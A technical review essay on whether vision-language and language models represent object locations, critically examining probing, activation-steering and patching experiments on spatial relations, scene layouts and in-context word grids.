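From most angles, objects that are close together on the floor also appear close together in the picture. The vision encoder labels each patch with its position in the picture, so an average over 16 frames could reproduce part of the floor plan without any representation of depth. Nearby objects may also have similar states because their patches have absorbed information from the same surroundings. To separate these explanations, one could test whether distances on the floor help predict how similar the objects' states are, beyond what their average distances in the pictures already predict.

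VLMs tend to judge the higher of two objects in a photograph to be further away. When Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the height codes of the image patches in two models, answers that had followed this rule changed 25 to 36 percentage points more often than answers that had not. These two models evidently use height in the picture as a proxy for depth.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested the distinction with rendered scenes in which the picture suggests the wrong answer to half the questions. In one scene, a cube looks too wide for a gap only because it is nearer to the camera. The cube covers 132 pixels and the gap 60, but on the floor the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85. Three commercial models set to reason only briefly (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5) all answered that the cube would not fit. Over all the questions, the models were 18 to 37 percentage points more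 accurate when the picture suggested the right answer, although part of that difference comes from items that are hard for other reasons. When given the floor coordinates and a definition of each relation instead of the picture, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly.

Dan also probed two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A linear probe read each object's floor position from the models' states about as well as from exact measurements of the picture. But when the models had to draw the scene from above, the ratio of depth to width in their maps was only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio. So a probe can decode a floor plan from a model's states even when much of that plan is missing from the model's output. The probe's success also proves little here, because the flat picture contains enough information for a probe to do about as well.

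### The causal test

To show that the Qwen model uses its map, Wang and Gao shifted the states of three objects from each of five scenes along an axis. They trained a ridge probe $W$ at layer 12 to predict the objects' coordinates. They chose the vector $v$ that raises the probe's x reading by one and leaves its other two readings unchanged, then added a multiple $\alpha v$ to all of an object's image tokens. They measured the change in the same probe's x reading. As a control, they used a vector of the same length for which the probe's reading is zero.

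| Push ($\alpha$) | Average change along the probe's axis | Average change with the control |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.102 | +0.020 |
| −0.15 | −0.056 | +0.005 |
| +0.15 | +0.071 | +0.009 |
| +0.30 | +0.091 | +0.001 |

Pushing along the probe's axis moved the reading in the direction of the push in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for the control. Wang and Gao call this the strongest causal evidence that the model uses the subspace.

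The way a residual stream works nearly guarantees the result. As shown earlier, a push along a probe's own direction changes its reading by a known amount, and the layer that follows only adds its own contribution $f$. The total change in the reading is therefore

$$\Delta = \alpha W v + W\left[f(h+\alpha v) - f(h)\right]$$

The x component of the first term equals $\alpha$ because of how Wang and Gao chose $v$. The second term is the layer's reaction, which could reverse the sign only by more than canceling the push. The reading moved by only 30% to 47% of the push, so the processing in between seems to have canceled more than half of it.

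This calculation doesn't use any layers after the one where the activations are read. Deleting those later layers would leave the model unable to answer any question, but the same 54 signs would still be correct. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a direction the model uses from one it doesn't use.

The control doesn't help because it uses a vector that the probe cannot detect, so $Wv = 0$ and the first term vanishes. Only the layer's response can then change the reading. Comparing 54 with 29 shows that the probe detects a vector chosen to change its reading but not one chosen to leave it unchanged. The small $p$-values confirm only that the readings differ.

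The test also doesn't use the subspace that the averaging produced. The paper's main text describes the push as running along that subspace's principal axis, but according to the appendix, the axis comes from the probe. The probe is at layer 12, while the correlations with the layout come from layer 17.

This experiment does not support the abstract's claim about the model's outputs, because it did not record the model's answers. Dan cites the paper as showing that a map of the scene can be "extracted and steered", but the steering changed only a probe's reading.

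To test whether the model uses this geometry, we would push the same image tokens but record the model's answer. Suppose the question is "Is the red cube closer to the camera than the blue sphere?" We could estimate from other scenes how the identity-free states of near objects differ from those of far ones. Adding that difference (near minus far), at its natural size, to the red cube's tokens should make "yes" more likely. If we ask instead whether the sphere is closer than the cube, the same push should make "no" more likely. The usual controls apply, such as a question about the cube's color and a sideways push of equal length.

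*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes much closer to this. It also pools the image tokens within each object's mask, then trains a probe to predict which of two objects is nearer from the difference between their states. The training images are balanced so that neither apparent size nor height in the image predicts depth on its own. The probe works on new combinations of object categories, and its accuracy drops sharply when the image is replaced while the question and token positions stay the same. The intervention strengthens the depth signal in the two objects' states. According to Dan, who repeated the result on the CueClash scenes, this corrects some of the model's answers. That is evidence of an effect on behavior, but only for the depth order of two objects, not a whole floor plan.

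### Swapping colors

Wang and Gao also argue that the Qwen model confuses what an object is with where it is. They rendered 50 scenes in three versions: the original, one with the objects' colors swapped, and one with their positions swapped. On questions such as "Which is closer to the magenta cube: the purple sphere or the cyan cube?", swapping colors changed 41.0% of the answers and swapping positions changed 48.6%. They reason that a model with a proper map would never change its answer when only the colors are swapped.

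But the questions identify the objects by color. If three cubes are in a row, with red at 0, blue at 1 and green at 5, blue is closer to red than green is. If the colors are exchanged so that green is at 0, red at 1 and blue at 5, green is 1 from red and blue is 4 from red. The correct answer is now green, so a model with a perfect map should change its answer.

If all the objects had the same shape and size, exchanging colors and exchanging positions would produce the same set of pictures, and the two rates should be about equal. With mixed shapes, moving magenta from a cube to a sphere may leave no magenta cube in the scene, and a question about that cube then has no correct answer. The 41.0% could therefore come from a model that locates every object correctly or from one that guesses. Comparing each answer with the correct answer for the new picture would help distinguish the two, provided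 that every object named in the question still exists.

For questions about left, right, front and behind, exchanging colors changed 3.5% of the model's answers and exchanging positions changed 7.3%. When positions are exchanged at random, the correct answer to these yes-or-no questions should change about half the time. The model's answers here therefore seem to depend very little on where the objects are, which makes it more important to test whether a layout in its states has any effect.

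### What the theorems cover

The mathematical part of the paper concerns vectors that make the Dirichlet energy as small as possible. It describes them with the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the closeness $W_{ij}$ of each pair of objects. For any list of numbers $z$, one per object, the Laplacian $L$ satisfies

$$z^\top L z = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2$$

which is the energy of that list. The eigenvectors of $L$ are lists at right angles to one another, ordered from the smoothest to the most uneven. On the shelf with three places, the smoothest list is constant and has no energy. The next is proportional to (−1, 0, 1), with energy 1 when scaled to length one, and the last is proportional to (1, −2, 1), with energy 3. The second list puts left, middle and right in the correct order.

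Wang and Gao prove that if the objects' vectors must keep a minimum spread in several directions, the arrangement with the lowest energy has these smooth lists as its principal components. A PCA plot of such vectors is called a Laplacian eigenmap. They also prove that for a very large number of objects spread evenly through a cube, the first three lists after the constant one approach $\cos \pi x$, $\cos \pi y$ and $\cos \pi z$. Each changes steadily from one side of the cube to the other, so it preserves the order of the objects along that axis. But the three are equally smooth, so any rotated mixture of them has the same energy, and PCA may not recover the separate axes.

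The rendered scenes have a few objects on a flat floor, not many objects in a cube. On a large square floor, the first two lists would still follow the two horizontal directions. The third would approach $\cos \pi x \cos \pi y$, which is high at two opposite corners, low at the other two, and unrelated to height.

More importantly, the theorems describe ideal vectors and don't show that a pretrained model has them. The energy is calculated from the true layout, so the vectors that minimize it reflect that layout whether or not they come from a transformer. The pretrained models' ratios of 0.88 and above are far from the minimum, yet the abstract presents the theorems as proof that the models' own representation corresponds to a Laplacian eigenmap.

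### Training with the energy as a penalty

Wang and Gao then train the models to have lower energy. They fine-tune some weights in the middle layers for 500 steps on questions about the rendered scenes, adding a penalty for vectors that do not fit the true layout. Here they take the identity directions from color and shape probes instead of from the averages. They compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning, with a penalty based on distances in the picture, and with training the model to write out the objects' coordinates. The table gives overall scores on two sets of spatial questions: VSI-Bench, which uses videos, and MindCube, which requires combining a few partial views.

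| Training | Qwen, VSI-Bench | Qwen, MindCube | InternVL, VSI-Bench | InternVL, MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
| Penalty from picture distances | 28.7 | 39.8 | 36.5 | 44.7 |
| Coordinates as text | 28.8 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 43.1 |
| Penalty from scene distances | 35.6 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 51.7 |

The largest gains in Qwen were on questions about relative direction, from 24.5 to 37.2 on the hard ones and from 47.9 to 60.0 on the easy ones. The paper prints the gain on the hard questions as 6.8 points, but the scores differ by 12.7. Its tables give Qwen's overall score on VSI-Bench as 35.6 in one place and 33.6 in two others. The average of the ten task scores is 35.9, which also matches the gain of 6.6 points printed next to one of the 33.6s, so 33.6 is probably a mistake.

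A more serious inconsistency concerns the strength of the penalty. One table gives Qwen's best result at a strength of 3, but the training details state that the main results used 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen scores 29.5 in the same table, only 0.2 points better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit depends on the strength, and at 9 both models did worse than without the penalty.

The penalty used in training divides the energy by the total squared distance between the objects and leaves out the minimum spreads that the first theorem requires. Minimizing this ratio alone would usually place all the objects along a single line, in the order of the smoothest list. Wang and Gao rely on the ordinary training objective to prevent this collapse. They also prove that a small penalty improves spatial accuracy if lowering the energy and lowering the error require compatible changes to the weights, but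 only experiments can show whether that condition holds.

If the gains are real, they do not come from making the vectors smoother in general, because the same kind of penalty with picture distances instead of the true ones brought no improvement. But the penalty supplies the true layout during training, so it may create a geometry that the pretrained model lacked or did not use. Higher scores after fine-tuning are therefore at most indirect evidence about the original model. Steering the objects' states before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers would show whether the training strengthened a map that the model already used or gave it a new one.

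## Scenes described in text: location vectors in language models

A VLM can copy its location vectors for an image from the vision encoder's position codes, but a written description has no such codes. If a model reads that a cup, a lamp and a vase stand in a row from left to right, it has to infer that the vase is on the right. Song and colleagues tested whether averaging still finds a vector for "right" in that case, and whether the model uses it.

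The VLM received each scene as an image and, separately, as a description paired with a blank white image. Its backbone, a text-only language model, received just the description. Most of the scenes are drawings of two or three colored shapes in a row or column. The others are photographs from What'sUp, a collection that shows the same objects in different arrangements (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023, *What's "up" with vision-language models?*).

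### Paired questions

A model that always answers "left" is right half the time if half the correct answers are "left", so Song and colleagues test pairs of questions with opposite answers. In a location swap, the cup and the lamp exchange places and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the scene stays the same, but the question changes from "Is the cup to the left or right of the lamp?" to "Is the lamp to the left or right of the cup?" A pair counts as consistent only if both answers are correct.

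The Vicuna language models, the backbones of four of the ten VLMs tested, answered "left" or "above" to nearly every question about the drawings. Their accuracy was 50%, and their consistency was zero on both tests.

LLaVA-1.6 with a Mistral backbone is a less obvious case. It answered 88.85% of the questions about the What'sUp photographs correctly, but its consistency was 81.03% under role reversal and 78.31% under location swap. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the consistency, the share of pairs with exactly one correct answer is $2(a-c)$. For role reversal this is 15.6%, and in another 3.3% of pairs both answers were wrong. With only two options, getting exactly one answer right means giving the same answer both times, so LLaVA's answer stayed the same after the reversal in about four fifths of the pairs it failed.

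The table gives accuracy and then location-swap consistency on What'sUp, in percent, for the three models that Song and colleagues later examined internally. Random guessing would make 25% of pairs consistent.

| Model | Image | Text, VLM | Text, backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion | 88.9 / 78.3 | 66.6 / 36.2 | 45.4 / 16.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 93.6 / 86.5 | 85.2 / 70.1 | 64.2 / 36.4 |
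| Pixtral, 12 billion | 84.5 / 70.3 | 82.0 / 63.4 | 72.6 / 45.5 |

All ten VLMs did best with images, and most did better with text than their backbones. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the improvement with text. They trained a small transformer to look up objects in texts that listed at most eight of them. It learned to rely on the order of the list, and its accuracy on longer lists was only 37.2%. After further training with images, where objects have no fixed order, it matched objects by their content, and its accuracy on the longer lists rose to 69.5%.

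That can't be the whole explanation, because training on images evidently doesn't help with text in every case. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B have the same backbone, which answered 85.8% of the questions about described drawings correctly. On the same descriptions, InternVL scored 94.7% and Qwen3-VL scored 83.1%.

Newer and larger models also contradict themselves, at least on harder questions. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested models on pairs of questions that swap the viewpoint and the object being faced, so the correct answers are mirror images. When proprietary models had to explore the scene themselves, 10% to 37% of their paired answers did not mirror each other.

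### Vectors for the description and the question

The word "cup" appears once in the description and again in the question, and the model's state at either mention can encode the cup's position. Song and colleagues estimate separate location IDs for the two mentions by subtracting the object means and averaging the remainders for each location. They give the mention in the question the same location label as the object in the description. For images, they use the tokens inside the object's bounding box instead of the mention in the description.

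The difference between the IDs for right and left gives a horizontal axis $v$. To compare two objects, Song and colleagues take their states in the question, subtract the object means, and compute

$$m = \left\langle \tilde h(\text{target}) - \tilde h(\text{reference}),\, v \right\rangle$$

If the cup's remainder is (0, −1) and the lamp's is (0, 1), the difference is (0, −2). The axis is (0, 2), so $m = -4$. The negative sign means the cup is to the left of the lamp. In new scenes, the sign of $m$ matched the true relation with high accuracy in all three settings, while using perpendicular axes gave accuracy little better than chance.

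Song and colleagues also plot the IDs for left, middle and right along this axis and find them in the correct order. Unrelated vectors would look the same, as with the grid plots of spatial IDs, so the plots don't distinguish a spatial line from three separate labels.

### Order of mention

Language models also represent the order in which a text mentions things, which could easily be mistaken for spatial position. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama-2-7B texts that listed the contents of seven boxes, followed by a question about one of them. The hidden states of the box names in the question lined up in order of mention along one principal component. Shifting the first box's state along this component made the model name the contents of the second box, and larger shifts made it name the contents of later boxes.

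Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a similar signal at the last token of the prompt. Zhou averaged the change in that token's state when the question switched from one fact in a list to another, then added this average while the model processed a question about a new list of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect.

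Listing each scene in both directions, as Song and colleagues do, keeps this signal out of the location IDs if there are only two objects:

| Direction of the description | Mentioned first | Mentioned second |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Left object | Right object |
| Right to left | Right object | Left object |

Taking the difference between left and right cancels the separate effects of order of mention and list direction. The remaining difference must depend on the two together, since the first object in a right-to-left list is the one on the right. A location axis found from text is therefore evidence that the model has combined order and direction, whereas an axis found from an image may only be a copy of the encoder's position codes.

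With three objects, the design breaks the link only partly. The objects at the ends are mentioned first in one description and third in the other, but the middle object is always second. If $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the parts of the state that depend on order of mention, the estimated difference between middle and left is

$$v(\text{middle}) - v(\text{left}) + m_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_1 + m_3)$$

The difference between right and left has no such extra terms. The extra terms above would cancel if the three order vectors were evenly spaced along a straight line. Zhou found that they are not, at least at the last token, where the vectors for later facts are closer together and those for four facts form a tetrahedron. The ID for "middle" therefore probably contains some of the signal for "second", and four of the six possible questions about a three-object scene involve the middle object. Listing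 the places in random order, in descriptions such as "The lamp is in the middle, the cup is on the left and the vase is on the right", would remove the problem.

### From the description to the answer

Song and colleagues use activation patching to follow the information through the layers. In pairs of scenes with swapped locations, they copy states from the original scene into a run on the swapped one and count how often the original answer returns. In the early layers, only patches to the image or description restore the original answer. Patches to the object words in the question become effective in the middle layers, and patches to the last token become effective in the late layers.

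Among the tokens in a text description, the object names are the most effective to patch. At the best layer, patching them restored the original answer in about 95% of cases in the VLMs and 73% in the backbones. A high rate is expected at the first layer, where patching these tokens is almost the same as restoring the original description. The effect's later move to the question's object words and then to the last token is more informative, because it matches the route Kang and colleagues proposed for images.

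With images, patching all the image tokens restored nearly every answer. Patching only the tokens inside the two objects' bounding boxes restored far fewer, and patching the whole rows or columns through the objects fell in between, as expected from the background signal that Cui, Prakash and colleagues describe.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues do the reverse. They put states from the swapped scene into a run on the original scene and measure both the answer and the comparison score $m$ at a later layer. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over all patched layers. These averages are well below the single-layer peaks because late patches have little effect, as the model has already moved the information elsewhere.

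| States replaced | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 62.9 | 69.1 | 51.2 |
| Image tokens in and around the objects | 34.0 | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Object names in the description, VLM | 17.7 | 24.3 | 13.7 |
| Object names in the description, backbone | 20.0 | 15.6 | 10.3 |

In every case, $m$ also moved toward its value in the swapped scene. This is weak evidence on its own, because replacing the source of the information would move almost any later quantity toward its value in the swapped run. The shift counts as a transfer of location only because the sign of $m$ separately predicts the relation between the objects.

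The experiment also doesn't show whether the change in $m$ caused the change in the answer. Patching the description could change both, with the last token getting the positions directly from the description. One test would be to patch the description while holding the question's object words at their original values. If the patch then no longer changed the answer, the information must have passed through those words. For images, tests by Salazar and colleagues already point to that route.

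### Steering the described positions

The strongest evidence that the models use the location IDs comes from changing the states of the object words in the question. Song and colleagues swap the two objects' locations by subtracting the old location's ID from each object's state and adding the new one. If the description puts a cup on the left and a lamp on the right, this shifts the cup's state toward the right and the lamp's toward the left, without changing the description. If the model compares these two states, it should now answer that the cup is to the right of the lamp. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed in this way at the most responsive layer.

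| Model | Image | Text, VLM | Text, backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 75.0 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 93.8 | 87.0 | 65.1 |
| Pixtral | 87.5 | 82.3 | 46.4 |

The two pushes are equal and opposite in this example, so if the vector only made the word "right" more likely whenever it was added to an object's state, its effects would cancel. The effect also appears mainly in the middle layers, where patching the same words worked.

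Disruption alone could change about half the answers, so 46% or 47% would be weak evidence without controls. Song and colleagues used three controls: random vectors of the same length, IDs computed from shuffled location labels, and perpendicular directions. All had much weaker effects. The results are convincing for InternVL in all three settings and for Pixtral in both VLM settings. For the LLaVA and Pixtral backbones, the controls indicate that the direction matters, but more than half the answers did not match it.

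The backbone results also show that location IDs can arise without any training on images, but not whether a VLM has one set of IDs for both images and text. Adding IDs estimated from images to the object words of a described scene would answer that question.

### Target and reference

To answer the question, the model needs to represent which object is the target and which is the reference, in addition to their location IDs. Swapping these roles flips the answer without moving either object.

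Song and colleagues look for this information by comparing the state of the same object in the two roles. A simple comparison would confound role with word order, because the target usually comes first in the question. Order can affect models' answers. On 400 questions balanced between left and right, *SEER* (2026) found that models placed the first object of the relation on the left in 60.91% of valid answers when they had to locate that object first, but in 34.26% when they had to locate it second. The figure was 51.76% when the models located each object separately.

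Song and colleagues therefore add a second wording, such as "Relative to the lamp, is the cup on the left or right?", in which the reference comes first. They average the difference between the two roles over both wordings:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{wordings}} \left[h(\text{as target}) - h(\text{as reference})\right]$$

This difference contains the effect of coming first instead of second in the first wording and the opposite effect in the other, so the effect of word order cancels. The average of $d$ over many objects is the role direction. Differences from scenes left out of the average pointed in nearly the same direction, so the models seem to represent the role similarly for different objects.

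Averaging over the two wordings does not cancel the effect of grammar, however, because the target is the subject of "is" in both, and the reference follows "of" or "relative to". The direction could therefore represent the grammatical subject instead of the object to be located. A question such as "Does the lamp have the cup on its left or right?" would distinguish these possibilities, because its subject is the reference, the lamp.

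To test whether the models use the direction, Song and colleagues subtracted $d$ from the target's state and added it to the reference's. At full strength, this should swap the two roles. The intervention lowered the correct answer's score relative to the reversed answer's by more than random perpendicular vectors of the same length did, mainly in the early and middle layers. Stronger interventions had larger effects. The paper reports the change in scores but not how many answers reversed, so this test is less direct than the one for location.

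### Gains on photographs

Adding $d$ to the target and subtracting it from the reference should make their roles clearer. Song and colleagues estimated the direction on two-object drawings, also used drawings to choose the layer and strength, and then applied all three to What'sUp unchanged. Here the "text" rows use written descriptions of the photographs.

| Model and input | Accuracy | Consistency, role reversal | Consistency, location swap |
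|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, image | 82.2 → 84.0 | 70.6 → 73.9 | 66.3 → 67.5 |
| InternVL3.5, image | 97.3 → 97.4 | 96.1 → 96.6 | 94.2 → 94.2 |
| Pixtral, image | 83.5 → 85.0 | 69.1 → 72.3 | 67.3 → 70.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6, text | 66.3 → 65.1 | 52.2 → 54.9 | 39.7 → 39.2 |
| InternVL3.5, text | 87.1 → 89.7 | 78.7 → 80.9 | 74.1 → 77.8 |
| Pixtral, text | 77.0 → 81.9 | 57.8 → 65.7 | 54.7 → 64.1 |

With the photographs, the gains from steering are small, at most 1.8 percentage points in accuracy and 3.3 in consistency. The descriptions leave more room for improvement, and on a third collection, GQA-Spatial, the consistency of InternVL's backbone under role reversal rose from 48.3% to 66.1%. LLaVA's results with text best fit the direction's proposed function, because consistency under role reversal improved while the other two measures fell slightly. The tables compare steered models only with unsteered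 ones, so they don't rule out that steering by the same amount in another direction would also help.

This kind of steering requires the researcher to know which object the question asks about but not where it is, so it doesn't give the model the answer. Adding the correct location IDs to the object words, however, supplies the positions. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) makes the same distinction for its method, which amplifies the spatial signal already present in about 1% of a model's attention heads. The method raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points in InternVL3.5-4B, 6.5 in Ministral3-3B and 7.9 in Gemma3-4B. Those averages include drawings and rendered scenes as well as photographs, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

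### Simple scenes and small models

Song and colleagues used only a few question templates and placed their shapes at fixed points on a 3-by-3 grid, so any line has at most three positions. They did not test whether an object halfway between left and middle would have a state halfway between the two IDs. The results are evidence for location labels that a model can compare, but not yet for a map with distances.

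The descriptions also state the whole arrangement in one sentence. If a text gives only separate relations, such as "The cup is left of the lamp" and "The vase is right of the lamp", the model has to work out the arrangement itself. On tasks of that kind, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* that positions were only weakly decodable in the middle layers and even less decodable near the output.

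The patching experiments use only pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer both times. This restriction is sensible for InternVL, but LLaVA's Mistral backbone got both answers right in only 25% of role-reversal pairs and 19% of location-swap pairs on the drawings, no better than guessing. Many of the remaining pairs may be lucky guesses, so they are poor evidence of how it answers correctly. However, its location IDs predicted object positions in new scenes well, and steering the role direction raised its accuracy on three-object drawings from 55.0% to 63.5%. The backbone seems to represent positions that it often fails to use, perhaps partly because it confuses the target with the reference.

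All three models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Salazar and colleagues found that image information takes the same route, through the words of the question, in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but they did not estimate location IDs or a role direction.

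## Word grids learned from the prompt: a geometry that averaging may create

Park and colleagues, whose version of Dirichlet energy appeared earlier, tested whether a language model forms a layout from text that never mentions places. They put 16 unrelated words on a 4-by-4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk over the grid, which is a long list of words such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" in which each word is a grid neighbor of the one before. Once the list is long enough, the model mostly predicts valid neighbors, and the average states of the 16 words form the grid when plotted.

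Park and colleagues conclude that the model reorganizes its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to do the task. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model simply copies pairs of words it has already seen. In this account, the copying leaves traces of each word's neighbors in the model's states, and averaging the states turns these traces into a grid.

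### The averages and the claim

At a given point in the list, Park and colleagues take the last 50 words and average each word's states over its occurrences. Some of the 16 words may not appear in those 50, so they run one prompt starting from each word and pool the results. They apply PCA to the 16 averages. At layer 26 of 32, the first two components show the grid more clearly as the list gets longer.

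These averages are not location IDs, because a word keeps its place throughout the prompt and its average therefore mixes identity with position.

Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to valid neighbors. A word has three neighbors on average, so a model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score 18.8%. In Arditi's reproduction, Llama reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Park and colleagues found that the Dirichlet energy of the averages reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, and they take this as a sign that the model learns the structure before using it. The timing is weak evidence, because some other process that strengthens with context could produce the layout early and the correct predictions a little later.

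They also considered copying and rejected it. In their simplest model of copying, the prediction is right as soon as the correct word has appeared anywhere in the list. For $n$ words and a list of length $l$, the probability of this is

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

On a grid of 25 words, it passes 98% after 100 steps, while Llama's accuracy rises slowly at first and then faster. A version that requires two appearances fits no better. These mismatches rule out only a perfect memory that works after one or two examples. Accuracy would also rise slowly with a copying mechanism that strengthens as examples accumulate.

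A model that had inferred the grid could in principle do better than copying, because it could predict a neighbor it has never seen follow the current word. So *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which runs the same task on smaller models, marks the point where copying becomes possible but does not treat that point as a limit on what a model can learn.

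### Induction circuits

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated sequence. Suppose "apple bird" occurs early in the list and "apple" appears again much later. At "bird", a previous-token head copies information from the word before it, so the state of "bird" records that "apple" preceded it. At the second "apple", an induction head attends to "bird" because its state contains that record, and raises the score of "bird" as the next word.

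In a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" is a neighbor of "apple", so this rule always gives a valid answer, and the model needs no map to apply it. If "bird" and "house" have each followed "apple", the head can divide its weight between them.

To test the explanation, Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on a random sequence repeated once. Arditi then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero during the grid task.

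| Heads removed | Accuracy at the end of the list |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Accuracy still rose as the list grew longer without the induction heads, but leveled off without the previous-token heads. Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid visible, while removing the top 32 previous-token heads made it lose its shape.

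The first result is more useful because it shows that the grid is not sufficient for the task. With the induction heads removed, the model still had its grid but gave less than half its probability to valid neighbors. The second result fits both accounts, since removing the previous-token heads would damage both the layout and the predictions whether or not the predictions depend on the layout. Zero ablation can also push states outside their normal range, and a model surely uses its previous-token heads for many other things besides word grids.

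### How mixing neighbors makes a grid

Arditi proposes that the layout arises because previous-token heads add some of the previous word's vector to the current word's state. Over many occurrences of a word, each of its neighbors sometimes comes just before it, so the word's average state combines its own vector with the mean of its neighbors' vectors.

To see whether this is enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 places a random vector $e_i$ with 4,096 entries and applied one round of mixing:

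$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of place $i$. A PCA plot of the original vectors shows a shapeless cloud. A plot of the mixed vectors shows a clear 4-by-4 grid, although no language model or learning is involved.

A ring of 12 words shows why this works, because we can do the calculation by hand. Think of a pattern as a list of 12 numbers, one for each word. The pattern $\cos(2\pi k i/12)$ completes $k$ waves on its way around the ring. With $k=1$, it is high on one side and low on the other, and with $k=6$ it alternates between high and low from each word to the next. The mean of a word's two neighbors is

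$$\frac12\left[\cos\frac{2\pi k(i-1)}{12}+\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+1)}{12}\right]=\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12}\,\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}$$

which is the same pattern multiplied by $\cos(2\pi k/12)$. Adding it to the word's own value multiplies the pattern by $1+\cos(2\pi k/12)$.

Random vectors contain all these patterns at about equal strength. Each $k$ from 1 to 5 has two versions, a quarter of a wave apart, and $k=6$ has only one. PCA removes the constant pattern, $k=0$, when it subtracts the mean.

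| Waves, $k$ | Factor | Share of variance before mixing | Share after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 18% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 18% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0 | 9% | 0% |

The two versions with one wave now account for half the variance, so they become the first two principal components. Their values are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of 12 points on a circle, so the plot shows a ring. Five rounds of mixing would raise these two components' share of the variance to about 90%. On a square grid, the smoothest patterns run from left to right and from top to bottom, so the plot shows a grid.

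Park and colleagues' own ring experiment used random pairs of neighbors instead of a walk. The second word of each pair follows a neighbor, but the first follows whichever word ended the previous pair. Averaging over both cases halves the neighbors' effect and gives the factor $1+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi k/12)$, so the smooth patterns are still the largest.

The plot suggests more spatial structure than the vectors contain. If the original vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the squared distance between any two of them is 2. After one round of mixing on the ring, it is 1 for neighbors, 2.5 for words two steps apart, and 3 for all other pairs. A word six steps away is therefore no further than a word three steps away, yet PCA places all 12 in order around a circle. The Dirichlet energy also falls, to 0.39 of its average over random reassignments. A low energy and a neat plot are therefore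 poor evidence that a model has inferred a whole map. A better test would be whether distances keep growing beyond two or three steps, although several rounds of mixing would also extend the range over which they grow.

Arditi found direct signs of mixing by plotting the 200 individual states from the end of a list instead of their averages. When "math" followed "plane", its states lay between the averages for those two words, and the same pattern held when it followed "egg". The states of one word thus formed separate clusters according to the word before it.

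### Directions that depend on the words

The mixing account also predicts which directions the layout should occupy. In the toy model, the left-to-right axis is a weighted sum of the 16 word vectors, with negative weights for words on the left and positive weights for words on the right. Rearranging the words changes the weights, which changes the axis.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, checked this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the planes of the first two components across repeated runs. The planes were very similar when the words stayed in the same places, but barely aligned when the same words were moved to new places. Ransome had not expected this and credits Arditi's mixing account with explaining it. The result roughly agrees with the toy model, in which randomly rearranging 16 words should put the planes about 1.32 apart on Ransome's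 measure, where two unrelated planes are about 1.41 apart.

No single vector seems to represent "right" in these word grids. This is a major difference from the location IDs that Kang and colleagues found for images, where one vector could move any object to the right. Averaging over many prompts with the words in different places, as the two-step method requires, would probably cancel out most of the grid.

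### What the toy model leaves out

Arditi lists several weaknesses in the argument. One is that a real attention head does not add the previous word's vector unchanged, because $W_O W_V$ can pass on only a small part of the space and may rotate what it passes on.

On the ring, the layout depends on how much the heads rotate the vectors they copy. If the copied vector has the same length as the original but is perpendicular to it, a pattern's variance is multiplied by $1+\cos^2(2\pi k/12)$. This factor is largest for the alternating pattern and equal for one wave and five waves, so PCA would separate every other word instead of drawing a ring. However, the smooth patterns have the most variance once the cosine between the copied vector and the original exceeds about 0.07. Mixing can therefore produce the ring even if the heads distort the vectors a great deal, provided that some of the original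 direction survives. The states lying between the averages for "plane" and "math" suggest that some of it survives.

A more serious problem is that the grid appears late. Previous-token heads work from the beginning of the list, so if mixing were the whole explanation, the layout should be visible early. A longer list also doesn't provide more states to average once it reaches 50 words, because the window stays at that size. The states themselves must therefore change as the context grows.

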